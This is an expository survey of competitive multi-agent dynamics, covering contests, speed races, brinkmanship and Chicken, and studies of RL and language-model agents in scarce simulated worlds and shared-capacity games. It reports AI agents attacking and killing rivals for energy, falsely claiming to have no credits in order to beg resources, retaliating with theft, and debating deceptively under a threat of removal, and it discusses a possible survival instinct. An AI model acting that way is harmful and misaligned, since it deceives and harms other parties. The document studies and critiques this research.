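If all ten players cut their spending to 4.5, their chances of winning would stay the same and each would net 5.5 instead of 1. But one player could then raise its spending to about 23, win 36% of the time and net about 13. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, restraint fails because each player can gain by abandoning it while the others hold back.

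Not all spending of this kind is wasted. Companies that race to develop a drug may produce useful research, even if only one gets the patent. Spending to be slightly faster than a rival usually produces much less of value.

### Speed races on stock exchanges

Trading firms have run such a race for years. When the price of an asset moves in one market, offers at the old price briefly stay open elsewhere. Fast traders rush to accept these offers, a practice known as latency arbitrage, while the traders who posted them rush to cancel. Firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and sites next to exchanges to gain a few millionths of a second.

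*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) uses complete message records from the London Stock Exchange for nine weeks in 2015. These records include failed attempts, so they show the losers of a race as well as the winner. Ordinary trading records show only the winner because they omit orders that arrive too late.

Traders raced 537 times a day, or about once a minute, to trade the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. These races accounted for 22% of trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races in stock markets worldwide were worth about $5 billion a year in total. They also estimated that eliminating the races would cut the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what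 investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%.

The $5 billion is the value of the prizes, and the study did not measure what firms spent to win them. Six firms won 82% of the races. If six equal firms competed for $5 billion in a Tullock contest, which works like a lottery, they would spend five-sixths of it, or about $4.2 billion. Actual spending could be lower, because unequal rivals tend to spend less. It could also be higher, because a race that the fastest firm nearly always wins rewards a small lead more than a lottery does.

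The prize exists because the exchange's rules require it to process orders one at a time. Even if every trader sees the news at the same instant and has identical equipment, the exchange processes one order first, and that trader takes the profit. If only one firm stopped investing in speed, it would lose more races. An exchange could end the contest by collecting orders over a short interval and processing them together, so that arriving slightly earlier brings no advantage. A computing service that handles requests strictly in order of arrival creates a similar prize for AI agents.

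### Brinkmanship

Players can also compete by taking risks. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), with nuclear crises in mind. A government cannot plausibly threaten to start a war that would destroy its own country, but it can plausibly resort to brinkmanship, which means doing something that might get out of hand and then waiting for the other side to back down.

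Let W be a player's payoff from winning, S its payoff from yielding and D its payoff from disaster. Suppose that if the player holds firm, disaster follows with probability r, and otherwise the rival yields. Holding firm is better than yielding if:

*(1 − r)W + rD > S, or r < (W − S)/(W − D)*

With W = 1, S = −1 and D = −10, the threshold is 2/11, so the player accepts up to about an 18% chance of a disaster ten times as bad as yielding. The table shows how the threshold changes with the payoffs.

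| Winning (W) | Yielding (S) | Disaster (D) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −10 | 18% |
| 1 | −1 | −100 | 2% |
| 1 | −5 | −10 | 55% |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 67% |

The last row could describe an agent whose objective counts only 2 of the 10 units of damage from a disaster. Such an agent will take risks that a principal who counts all 10 would reject. The third row fits an agent whose instructions treat backing down as close to total failure.

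A series of risks that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose each step of a crisis carries a 10% risk of disaster, and both players always expect the other to yield after one more step. The risk at each step is below the 18% threshold, but the chance of disaster over five steps is 41%. As in the dollar auction, each player's mistake is to keep expecting the other to stop soon. If both players knew each other's thresholds, the one with the lower threshold would have good reason to yield at the start.

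### Agents that will not yield

A player can gain from being unable to back down. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a paper on simulated nuclear crises, summarises Schelling's view that credible commitments can force an opponent to retreat, and that seeming unpredictable or even irrational can help.

Suppose two players play Chicken with the payoffs above, and each gets 0 if both yield. If one player visibly cannot yield, the other does best by yielding, because −1 is better than −10. The committed player then gets 1. A principal who would back down may therefore benefit from handing the decision to an agent that never will. An AI agent seems well suited to this, since its principal can give it a fixed objective and leave it to act alone.

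The tactic fails if both principals use it, because two agents that cannot yield get −10 each. Choosing what kind of agent to deploy is then a game of Chicken between the principals.

Committing to hold firm also fails if the rival cannot see the commitment, because the rival then cannot react to it. In this game's mixed equilibrium, each player holds firm 10% of the time. This is lower than 18% because a player that yields now gets 0, instead of −1, when its rival also yields. Against a rival playing this mix, an agent that always holds firm averages −0.1, the same as one that always yields.

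AI agents have serious difficulty showing rivals that they are committed to holding firm, because their instructions are usually private and a principal can change them in seconds. If an agent tells a rival "I cannot back down," the rival has little reason to believe it, since an agent that could back down would say the same thing.

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) reports simulations of a game with the same payoffs. Some players were programs that learned from experience. Others were simulated humans that knew the payoffs and assumed their opponent would make the best response to whatever they chose. The simulated humans always held firm, and the learning programs gave way to them. When two simulated humans met, each expected the other to yield, and they crashed every time. They weighed losses more than twice as heavily as gains, but this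 did not prevent the crashes because neither considered a crash possible.

Learning programs that remembered the last two rounds did better against one another. In some pairings, each yielded only 60% to 80% of the time, but in most settings their average payoffs were close to 0. If they had chosen independently at those rates, crashes would have lowered the average to between −1.6 and −0.4. Their memory probably let them take turns.

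### When a softer agent earns more

Holding firm helps a player in Chicken because the rival retreats, but in other kinds of competition the rival fights back. The economists Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed in 1987 that this difference determines what instructions a company's owners should give its managers, and the same reasoning applies to AI agents.

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce. Suppose two firms compete, the price is 80 minus their total output, and each unit costs 20 to make. If both firms' agents maximise profit, each makes 20 units and earns 400. If one firm instead tells its agent to maximise a mixture of 40% profit and 60% revenue, that agent behaves as if each unit cost only 8, so it makes 28 units. The rival's best response is to cut its output to 16. The first firm's profit rises to 448, and the rival's falls to 256.

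In the second market, firms choose prices for similar products. Each firm sells 80 units, minus 3 for every dollar of its own markup and plus 2 for every dollar of its rival's. If both agents maximise profit, each sets a markup of $20 and earns $1,200. Here a firm gains by making its agent less aggressive. If it tells the agent to treat each unit as costing about $5.33 more than it does, the agent raises its markup to $23, and the rival responds by raising its own to $21.

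The table shows one firm's profit in each market, depending on which firms give their agents the special instruction.

| Market and instruction | Neither firm | This firm only | Rival only | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity competition: favour revenue | 400 | 448 | 256 | 288 |
| Price competition: charge more | 1,200 | 1,219 | 1,323 | 1,344 |

In both markets, each owner does better by giving the instruction, whatever the rival does. In quantity competition, this puts the owners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both end up with aggressive agents and lower profits, while customers pay 32 instead of 40. In price competition, both owners gain and customers pay more. Agents that claim shares of a fixed capacity are closer to the first case, and agents that set prices are closer to the second. The instruction has these effects only if rivals can observe it and believe that it will last.

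### How language models play Chicken

Most language models yield readily in simple versions of Chicken. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 38 games. In the Chicken games, 20 of the models chose the risky option in fewer than 9% of rounds. The same models differed much more in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, so how a model plays Chicken is a poor guide to how it plays those games.

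The largest models played only once against each of a few scripted opponents, so the results for each of these models are rough. A model that rarely takes risks is not necessarily cautious, because with the payoffs above, a player in equilibrium would hold firm only 10% of the time.

Smaller models vary widely in how often they hold firm, even within one family. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten openly available models against one another in single rounds, repeating each pairing 300 times. An 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite held firm in 96% of rounds, while versions with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters never did.

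A user who chose the 8-billion version would deploy an agent that almost never yields, perhaps without knowing it. That agent scored 69.6 out of 100, while the 3-billion version scored 87.5. Its opponents had no record of earlier rounds, so they could not learn to give way to it.

Realistic stories produce less yielding than Affonso's abstract games. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to advise one side in 379 Chicken scenarios based on AI risks, while another copy of the same model advised the other side. Both copies recommended yielding in 77% of cases, whereas both recommended cooperating in 47% of Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios. Cobben and colleagues think the severity of a crash deters models that would otherwise defect.

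Claude Opus 4.5 reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 92% of the Chicken scenarios, and Qwen3 8B did so in 36%. These results are probably better than they would be in practice because each model played against copies of itself. Across all six types of game in the benchmark, pairing different models lowered the average score by 6 percentage points. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models reached the best combined outcome less often in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

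These experiments test whether a model yields when it faces a fixed set of payoffs. None of them includes a risk of disaster that rises while each side waits for the other to yield, so they are weak evidence about brinkmanship.

Cobben and colleagues gave six models Chicken scenarios, in which the two sides crash if both hold firm. Crashes rose from 6% of scenarios to 26% when the prompt described an exchange of messages between the sides, and to 38% when it described a binding contract. Models often held firm when told that the other side would yield. Holding firm is the best response to a rival that is certain to yield, but the sides crash if both receive that assurance and act on it. Each side has a reason to break an agreement that both will yield, but not an agreement on which one will.

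## Attacks on rivals in simulated worlds of scarcity

A player in Chicken chooses between two moves with a few possible payoffs. An agent in a simulated world also has to find food, track rivals and decide whether an attack is worth the time. Researchers can vary the food supply and count the attacks. Scarcity makes fighting more common in the Hawk–Dove game, and the early experiments tested whether programs that learn by trial and error would also fight more when food was scarce.

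### Learning to tag a rival

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had two programs collect apples on a grid in a game called Gathering. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed delay. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits "tag" the rival, removing it from play for a set time. Tagging is aggression in the strict sense because neither player gains or loses points from a hit, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

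The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions. For each situation and action, the program keeps an estimate, Q, of the future points it can expect. After every action, it corrects the estimate:

*new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)*

Here α sets the speed of learning, and γ, the discount factor, reduces the weight of later points. Suppose the estimate for firing is 2. Firing earns no points but removes the rival, and the best action in the resulting situation has an estimate of 3. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate for firing rises to 2 + 0.1 × (0 + 2.97 − 2), or about 2.1. After many such corrections, a program may fire rather than collect a nearby apple.

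A neural network produced the estimates because the game has too many situations to list. Each program began by acting at random and gradually shifted to choosing the action with the highest estimate about 90% of the time. It treated its rival as part of the environment and did not predict how the rival would learn.

Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged player stayed out. After 40 million steps of training, players fired more often when apples grew back slowly or tagged players stayed out longer. These differences appeared early in training. Where further training changed the rate of firing, the rate almost always rose.

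In Gathering, the attacker collects apples alone while its rival is away, so lengthening the absence makes an attack both more harmful and more profitable. Worse injuries make fighting less profitable in Hawk–Dove, where the winner gains nothing from the loser's injury.

Leibo and colleagues matched players trained amid plenty against players trained amid scarcity and averaged their scores to identify the underlying game. Where the scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players that both fire tend to take turns being out of the game, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A player that never fires at a rival that does gets no such time, so a player that stopped attacking on its own would score lower.

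Players with larger neural networks tagged rivals more often. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of hitting a moving rival, which takes more skill than collecting apples. In their other game, Wolfpack, two hunters earned more if they caught their prey together, and larger networks made them more cooperative. Teamwork was the harder behaviour to learn in Wolfpack, so in both games greater capacity favoured the harder behaviour.

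Players that gave more weight to the future tagged more, because an attack brings its reward only later. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 50 steps away keeps 61% of its value, compared with about 0.5% at a factor of 0.9. But even patient players did not learn to attack when apples grew back faster than one player could collect them.

No prompt described danger or rivalry, so these programs could not have been acting out a familiar story. Firing was one of eight actions, and the others were steps, turns and standing still. A player could leave its rival alone but had no way to agree to share.

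### When removing rivals protects the resource

Apples in Gathering always grow back. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) studies a world in which players can destroy the supply. At each step, a missing apple has a 10% chance of returning if more than four others remain close by, a 1% chance if one or two remain, and no chance if none do. If players strip a patch, it stays bare until the game restarts after 1,000 steps. A player hit by a rival's beam is removed from the game for 25 steps.

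Groups of Q-learners went through three phases in this world:

- **Naivety, up to about game 900.** Players learned to find apples and nearly stopped tagging, which brought no benefit while apples were plentiful.
- **Tragedy, up to about game 1,500.** They harvested so efficiently that they wiped out the supply about halfway through each game. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.
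- **Maturity, from then on.** Players discovered that when few apples were left, tagging a rival saved those apples for themselves. They then began to tag in less scarce conditions too. The total harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its early level.

The attacks raised the harvest because they kept some players out of the game, which gave the apples time to grow back. In a control that supports this explanation, Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, and players frequently exhausted the apples before the game ended. Anyone who tracked only the total harvest would have seen a steady recovery in the third phase but not the attacks that contributed to it.

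Late in training, players that tagged scored higher than players that did not, no matter how many others tagged, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to tag. The average score would have been highest if seven players had refrained. Some tagging helped the group, but the players' incentives led to too much of it.

The gains were also unequal. In one experiment, only one of 12 players could tag. It drove the others out of a small territory and left enough apples there for more to grow. The others stripped the rest of the map and scored lower. In another experiment, all 12 could tag, but walls divided the apples among four rooms. When each room had a single entrance, the first player to learn to guard an entrance took most of the apples for a long time. On a map with one especially productive room, the other players never caught up.

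In this world, an attack took the attacker little time and removed the victim for only 25 steps. Players could not agree on a harvest limit, which might have protected the apples without attacks. The result applies to resources that overuse can destroy, and it shows that attacks can partly make up for a missing rule.

Later benchmarks make it easier to check how widely such results hold. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine worlds that run on graphics processors, including three versions of the apple commons. Training is at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot 2.0, an earlier collection of such worlds. For a simple game, a billion steps take under three hours instead of 150 or more.

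In one version of the commons, the apples grow in two rooms that players can guard with a beam. Even though they could keep rivals out, players rewarded only for their own apples averaged a return of only 71, compared with 338 when all players shared one reward. The recovery in the 2017 experiment may therefore depend on its map, its learning method or how long players were removed.

Guo and colleagues also placed selfishly trained players among cooperative ones. In an open field, a single selfish player severely reduced everyone else's harvest. On a map with two rooms, this took more than one selfish player, because a player that had stripped one room still had to find its way into the other. They measured cooperation in these worlds by the number of apples left on the map, which does not count attacks, so a poor score could come from constant fighting or from peaceful overharvesting.

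### Language models with little energy left

Q-learners start with no information about apples or beams, whereas language models have been trained on a great deal of text about hunger, war and games. Their behaviour may therefore depend on how a prompt describes the simulated world as well as on which actions earn rewards.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed models in a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Agents use 2 units of energy to take a step and 1 to stay put, gain 50 when they find food, and die if they run out. They can send messages, share energy, reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The prompt gave them no goal.

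In 1,000-step runs where food kept reappearing, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked, while GPT-4.1 mini mostly reproduced. Masumori and Ikegami then created extreme scarcity by putting two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. They tested eight models with the standard prompt and again with one extra sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

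| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five of the eight models never attacked in these trials. These included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each the larger model in its pair, although Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models are more aggressive.

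The samples are small. The percentages and their spread fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o attacked in five trials with the standard prompt and in one with the "game" prompt. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time. Six trials without an attack are also weak evidence that a model is peaceful, since a model that attacks a third of the time would have no attacks in six trials about 9% of the time.

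The prompt made attacking an obvious option. It stated that agents could "attack and kill" others to get their energy, and the form that agents filled in each turn had a line for naming a target. The form also had a line for sharing, so a less harmful action was just as visible. Masumori and Ikegami saw similar behaviour in preliminary tests with milder wording, either "attack and eliminate" or just "attack".

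An attack could only delay death, because there was no food to find afterwards. An agent that took all 20 of its rival's units would roughly double its remaining time. In many trials, agents instead searched for food together until both died. The scenario therefore tests what a model does when every option ends in death, which is a much narrower question than how it competes when food is scarce but can still be found.

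The "game" prompt adds a sentence telling models that the world is a game, to test whether they attack only because they think it is one. If they did, the sentence should not reduce attacks, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked less with it. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct. However, a grid with coordinates and energy points looks like a game even without the added sentence, and the sentence may have changed what the model considered acceptable play.

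Another of their experiments is evidence against a single survival instinct, because a model's readiness to kill for energy was a poor predictor of how hard it would try to stay alive. The researchers told agents to fetch a treasure that lay beyond a lethal poison zone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attacked in half of its trials with the standard prompt, obeyed every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which never attacked, obeyed only a third of the time. GPT-4o's behavior was more consistent with a survival instinct, since it attacked often and mostly avoided the poison.

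### A threat of removal in a debate

Competitive wording can also change how models argue. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told debating agents that the loser would get no benefits and be removed from the platform. These agents exaggerated their own merits and used inflammatory language more often than agents in an ordinary debate. Adding a fair judge made this behaviour less frequent but left the pattern much the same.

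The ordinary debate is a useful control because it shows that these models don't argue this way whenever they disagree. But the threat combines competition for a prize with a danger to the agent's existence, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them mattered. The agents could also compete only with words, and boasting is a poor proxy for sabotage, though inflammatory language could count as aggression if it is meant to weaken a rival's standing with the judge.

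### Selfish agents that attack each other

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, instructed agents in a simulated prehistoric society to have different moral outlooks. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, kin-focused agents about their families, reciprocal agents about those who shared their concern for others, and universal agents about everyone. Each run began with two agents of each type, all using GPT-5-mini. They could gather plants, hunt, share, send messages and reproduce. They could also rob other agents of health points or fight them, but fighting only did damage and gave the attacker no health.

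When food was plentiful, some selfish agents survived to the end of two of eight runs. When food was scarce, a few agents killed others. Selfish agents attacked other selfish agents, reasoning that such agents would never help or share and were therefore dangerous competitors. Kin-focused agents also attacked selfish agents pre-emptively. Universal agents did not treat others as threats in this way.

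Zhou and colleagues call the killings among selfish agents "self-purging" and suggest that they help explain why selfishness fails, but their survival figures offer little support for this explanation. Selfish agents survived to the end in one of four runs with scarce food, the same proportion as with plentiful food. Kin-focused agents did much worse under scarcity, surviving in none of four runs, compared with six of eight when food was plentiful.

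The agents could also see one another's moral types in the runs with scarce food, where the killings among selfish agents occurred. Zhou and colleagues hid the types in four other runs, and selfish agents died out in all of them after their aggressive behaviour revealed their type. Real agents seldom carry such reliable labels. Without them, agents might attack less often for lack of a clear target, or more often by mistake.

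All the agents had instructions to maximise survival and reproduction, and the selfish ones also had instructions to ignore everyone else. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of what GPT-5-mini would do without such a prompt. The instructions did not specify whom to attack, but the selfish agents singled out other selfish agents, even though a more generous agent would have been less likely to expect an attack.

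Two other models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, gave similar results in the basic setting, where kin-focused agents again did best. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the scarce-food runs with those models, so the evidence for self-purging comes from a few killings by one model.

### Fifteen days in Emergence World

The experiments above lasted for minutes or a limited number of turns. *Emergence World*, a May 2026 report from Emergence AI, describes simulated towns that ran for 15 days. Each town had ten agents with more than 120 tools for tasks such as travelling, writing, voting and trading. Agents lost energy over time and needed credits to recharge. Four towns each used a different model, and a fifth used a mixture of all four.

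The table shows the number of crimes, meaning successful punches, thefts and acts of arson, and how many agents were alive at the end.

| Town | Crimes | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

The Grok town lasted only about four days. Its agents committed around 4.6 crimes each per day, the same rate as in the Gemini town, or slightly more after accounting for agents that died early. The two models were therefore about equally violent while their towns lasted, even though their crime totals differed.

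A town with few crimes did not always work well. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly attacked anyone, but they neglected to recharge, and all died within seven days. The Claude agents kept order and passed many laws, with 98% of votes in favour.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper on the same experiment, describes how violence began and escalated within a single run of the Grok town. One agent punched another, which punched back at once. An hour later, a third agent threatened the second and then stole its credits, and the victim threatened to put a bounty on the thief. By the end of the first day, five agents had committed violations.

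They also checked for lies by comparing agents' claims with the record of their credits. Agents in the Claude town falsely claimed 18 times to have no credits left, typically to obtain some from others. There were three such claims in the Gemini town and four in the Grok town. An agent that begs under false pretences takes resources from others without committing any of the three crimes, so agents may have exploited each other even in a town with no recorded crimes.

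#### What changed when models were mixed

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Akkil and colleagues compared the share of actions that were violations in this town with the share in each model's own town.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
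| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Emergence AI emphasises the Claude result and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, but the evidence for this is thin. The two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. A Gemini agent had twice burned down that agent's home and the town library. On the tenth day, the Claude agent threatened the arsonist once and stole from it twice. It committed no violations against anyone else, which is closer to tit-for-tat than to adopting a general habit of crime. Agents in the Claude town might also have retaliated if someone had burned down their homes, but nobody did.

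The fall in Grok's rate is much larger, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained the Grok agents. But part of the fall could come from the models having different roles in the two towns. In the all-Grok town, one Grok agent was a "conflict mediator" whose prompt told it to create conflict. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent had that role.

An agent's role only partly explains how often it committed violations. The risk researcher committed violations in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok in the all-Grok town, and in 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed town. Agents running on the same model also differed greatly. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 91% of the violations in the mixed town, while the third, the conflict mediator, committed hardly any.

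The published figures come from one run of each town. The company reports that repeat runs showed the same broad pattern, though the numbers varied. Its two publications also give different counts for the mixed town, with 352 crimes in one and 237 violations in the other. The company used cheaper models because running them continuously for 15 days is expensive, and more capable models could behave differently.

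#### How far the prompts invited violence

Only a few of the more than 120 tools in Emergence World were for attacking, so agents had many peaceful options. The rules also prohibited theft, violence and arson. In these respects, it is a fairer test than a scenario where agents can do little except attack or lose.

But the prompts also encouraged conflict. They warned agents in capital letters that running out of energy would kill them. An agent could steal up to ten credits at once, though agents began with only three. Agents also needed "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to replenish it, though it also said that physical violence was a crime. Several roles came with more aggressive instructions. The conflict mediator was told to use physical confrontations, the resource strategist could destabilise rivals, and the intelligence specialist was told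 to take what it could.

Under the arson tool's description, agents were to use it only if their "character" was driven to destruction, revenge or chaos. A model could reasonably take this as a cue to role-play and write a dramatic story, and no condition in the experiment tested whether this happened.

Akkil and colleagues argue that if violence is high under identical rules, the cause is the model rather than the environment. Identical rules do help to compare models, and a gap between 683 crimes and none is unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment cannot show how much violence the rules themselves produced. Testing this would require a second set of towns with the same models, in which punching brought no influence and no role called for confrontation. Because all the towns had the same rules for energy and credits, the experiment also does not show whether scarcity made any of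 these models more violent.

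## Overload when many agents request the same capacity

The agents in Emergence World could steal from their neighbours when credits ran low. Agents that share a server or a charging station may have no way to attack each other, but they can still make the resource unusable by all requesting it at once.

In the simplest model, N agents share a system that can serve C requests at a time. In each round, every agent decides whether to send one request or wait, without knowing what the others will do. If more than C agents send requests, the system is overloaded. Depending on its design, it may then turn some agents away, slow down for everyone or crash. Without a scheduler to make them take turns, the agents have to guess when capacity will be free.

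### Similar choices and excessive demand

Suppose seven agents share a system with a capacity of three. If each requests one unit with probability 3/7, average demand equals capacity. The table compares seven independent choices with the extreme case in which all seven always make the same choice.

| Requests in a round | Independent choices | Identical choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 57% |
| 1 to 3 | 63% | 0% |
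| 4 to 6 | 34% | 0% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 43% |

Overload occurs in 35% of rounds when agents choose independently and in 43% when they all make the same choice. The difference in severity is much larger than the difference in frequency. When the choices are identical, every overload includes requests from all the agents, so demand is more than twice the capacity. Independent agents all request capacity together in only about one round in 377. Agents that make identical choices also leave the system idle more than half the time.

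Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for the cases in between:

*variance of total demand = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]*

Here p is each agent's probability of asking, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. In the example above, the variance is 1.7 if ρ is 0, 3.8 if ρ is 0.2 and 12 if ρ is 1. Even a weak correlation therefore makes demand vary much more.

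Agents can also cause overload by asking too often, even if they choose independently. If each of the seven agents asks with a probability of 2/7 instead of 3/7, overload falls from 35% of rounds to 11%, but average demand is only two of the three available units. You therefore can't tell from the overload rate alone whether agents acted alike or asked too often.

### El Farol and the minority game

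In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), the economist W. Brian Arthur described 100 people who each decide whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. They know past attendance but cannot communicate. Any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong. For example, if all 100 expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is crowded. The problem is named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe.

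Arthur simulated agents that each had several simple forecasting rules and followed whichever had been most accurate so far. After a week with 35 visitors, an agent using a rule that predicts the same attendance again goes to the bar, while one using a rule that predicts the mirror image around 50, which is 65, stays at home. Average attendance converged to 60, but weekly attendance kept fluctuating.

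This balance depends on the agents having different rules. If they all had the same rules and the same attendance record, they would all follow the same forecast, so either everybody or nobody would turn up.

Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, simplified the problem into what physicists call the minority game. An odd number of agents choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Each agent remembers which side won in the last few rounds and has a handful of strategies that each specify a choice for every possible history. With a memory of three rounds, there are eight possible histories and 256 possible strategies.

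According to *Minority Games* (Yeung and Zhang, 2008), a group's performance depends on the ratio of possible histories to agents. If each agent has two strategies, the group does best when this ratio is about 0.34. When the ratio is much lower, many agents have similar strategies and move as a crowd, and the group does worse than if every agent tossed a coin. When it is much higher, the group does about as well as it would by tossing coins. A group of 101 agents passes the best ratio when its memory grows from five rounds to six.

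A longer memory can therefore help by making the agents' responses more varied, rather than by improving their forecasts. Yeung and Zhang report that fluctuations hardly change if all the agents see the same random string instead of the true history.

Challet and Zhang also tested the effect of copying successful agents by repeatedly replacing the worst player with a copy of the best. When they allowed small changes in the copies, fluctuations fell over time. With exact copies, the population eventually consisted of clones of one player and produced "tremendous waste". Users who all switch to the most successful agent could cause the same problem, even if that agent does no harm when few people use it.

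### Large and small language models

Mori and Johnson had language models play the El Farol game in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents per run. The agents knew the capacity, the number of players and recent demand, but could not communicate. An agent scored 1 point if it requested capacity when demand was within the limit, or if it waited when demand exceeded the limit. Otherwise it lost 1 point.

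With four agents and a capacity of two, overload occurred in 72.5% of rounds in runs with larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 53.8% in runs with smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku). If each agent had decided by an independent coin flip, the rate would have been 31%. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can produce worse collective results. But they acknowledge that the two groups may also have differed in their personality prompts and in how the researchers added randomness.

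Personality prompts affected how often overload occurred. With three agents running the larger model and a capacity of one, overload occurred in 25% of rounds when all the agents were prompted to be cautious, 70% when they were contrarian, 81% when they followed trends and 89% when they were optimistic. If each agent had independently requested capacity with a probability of one-third, the rate would have been 26%.

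The coin flip is a demanding benchmark because the scoring rule encourages overload. An agent that waits earns a point only if the others overload the system. With four agents and a capacity of two, each agent requests capacity about 65% of the time in the equilibrium where all agents behave alike, which causes overload in 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to this rate, so their results do not show that they misunderstood the game. The larger models exceeded it.

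Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents overloaded the system because they reasoned alike, but their figures indicate that the agents also requested capacity too often. In the four-agent game, overload requires at least three requests. If agents made requests half the time on average, overload could occur in at most two-thirds of rounds, however closely their choices matched. The larger models must have made requests more than half the time.

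The three optimistic agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. Three independent agents that each asked 80% of the time would cause overload in 90% of rounds, which is about the rate observed. Similar reasoning may have led all three to ask too often, but their choices did not need to be correlated to overload the system.

### When sophistication helps

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) varied the capacity from one to six for seven agents. The agents used very small, old models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. Johnson argues that such models are realistic for cars, medical monitors and other devices that must make decisions without a reliable internet connection.

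These models did not reason about the resource. Each received a list of recent demand figures and predicted the next number. Outside code then converted the prediction into a probability of asking:

*probability of asking = d × f + (1 − d) × (1 − f)*

Here f is the model's estimate of the chance that demand will be within capacity, and d is the agent's tendency to follow its model. If f is 0.3, an agent with d = 1 requests capacity 30% of the time, and one with d = 0 does the opposite and requests it 70% of the time.

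Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

| Level | Different models | Learning | Group formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Learning let each agent adjust d. More outside code grouped agents with similar values of d into "tribes" and let them leave if their loyalty fell too low. At Level 1, each agent requested capacity at random, with probability C/N.

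When capacity was three or less, the coin flip caused the least overload. Level 2 did worst because identical agents that learn can all end up acting together. Once capacity reached four, Levels 4 and 5 did best, so sophistication began to help when the system could serve about half the agents.

Group formation reduced overload when capacity was scarce and increased it when capacity was plentiful. In a population of 15, it lowered the overload rate by 12 percentage points with a capacity of six and raised it by 9 points with a capacity of ten. Johnson explains that the seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left alone, which limited how many acted together.

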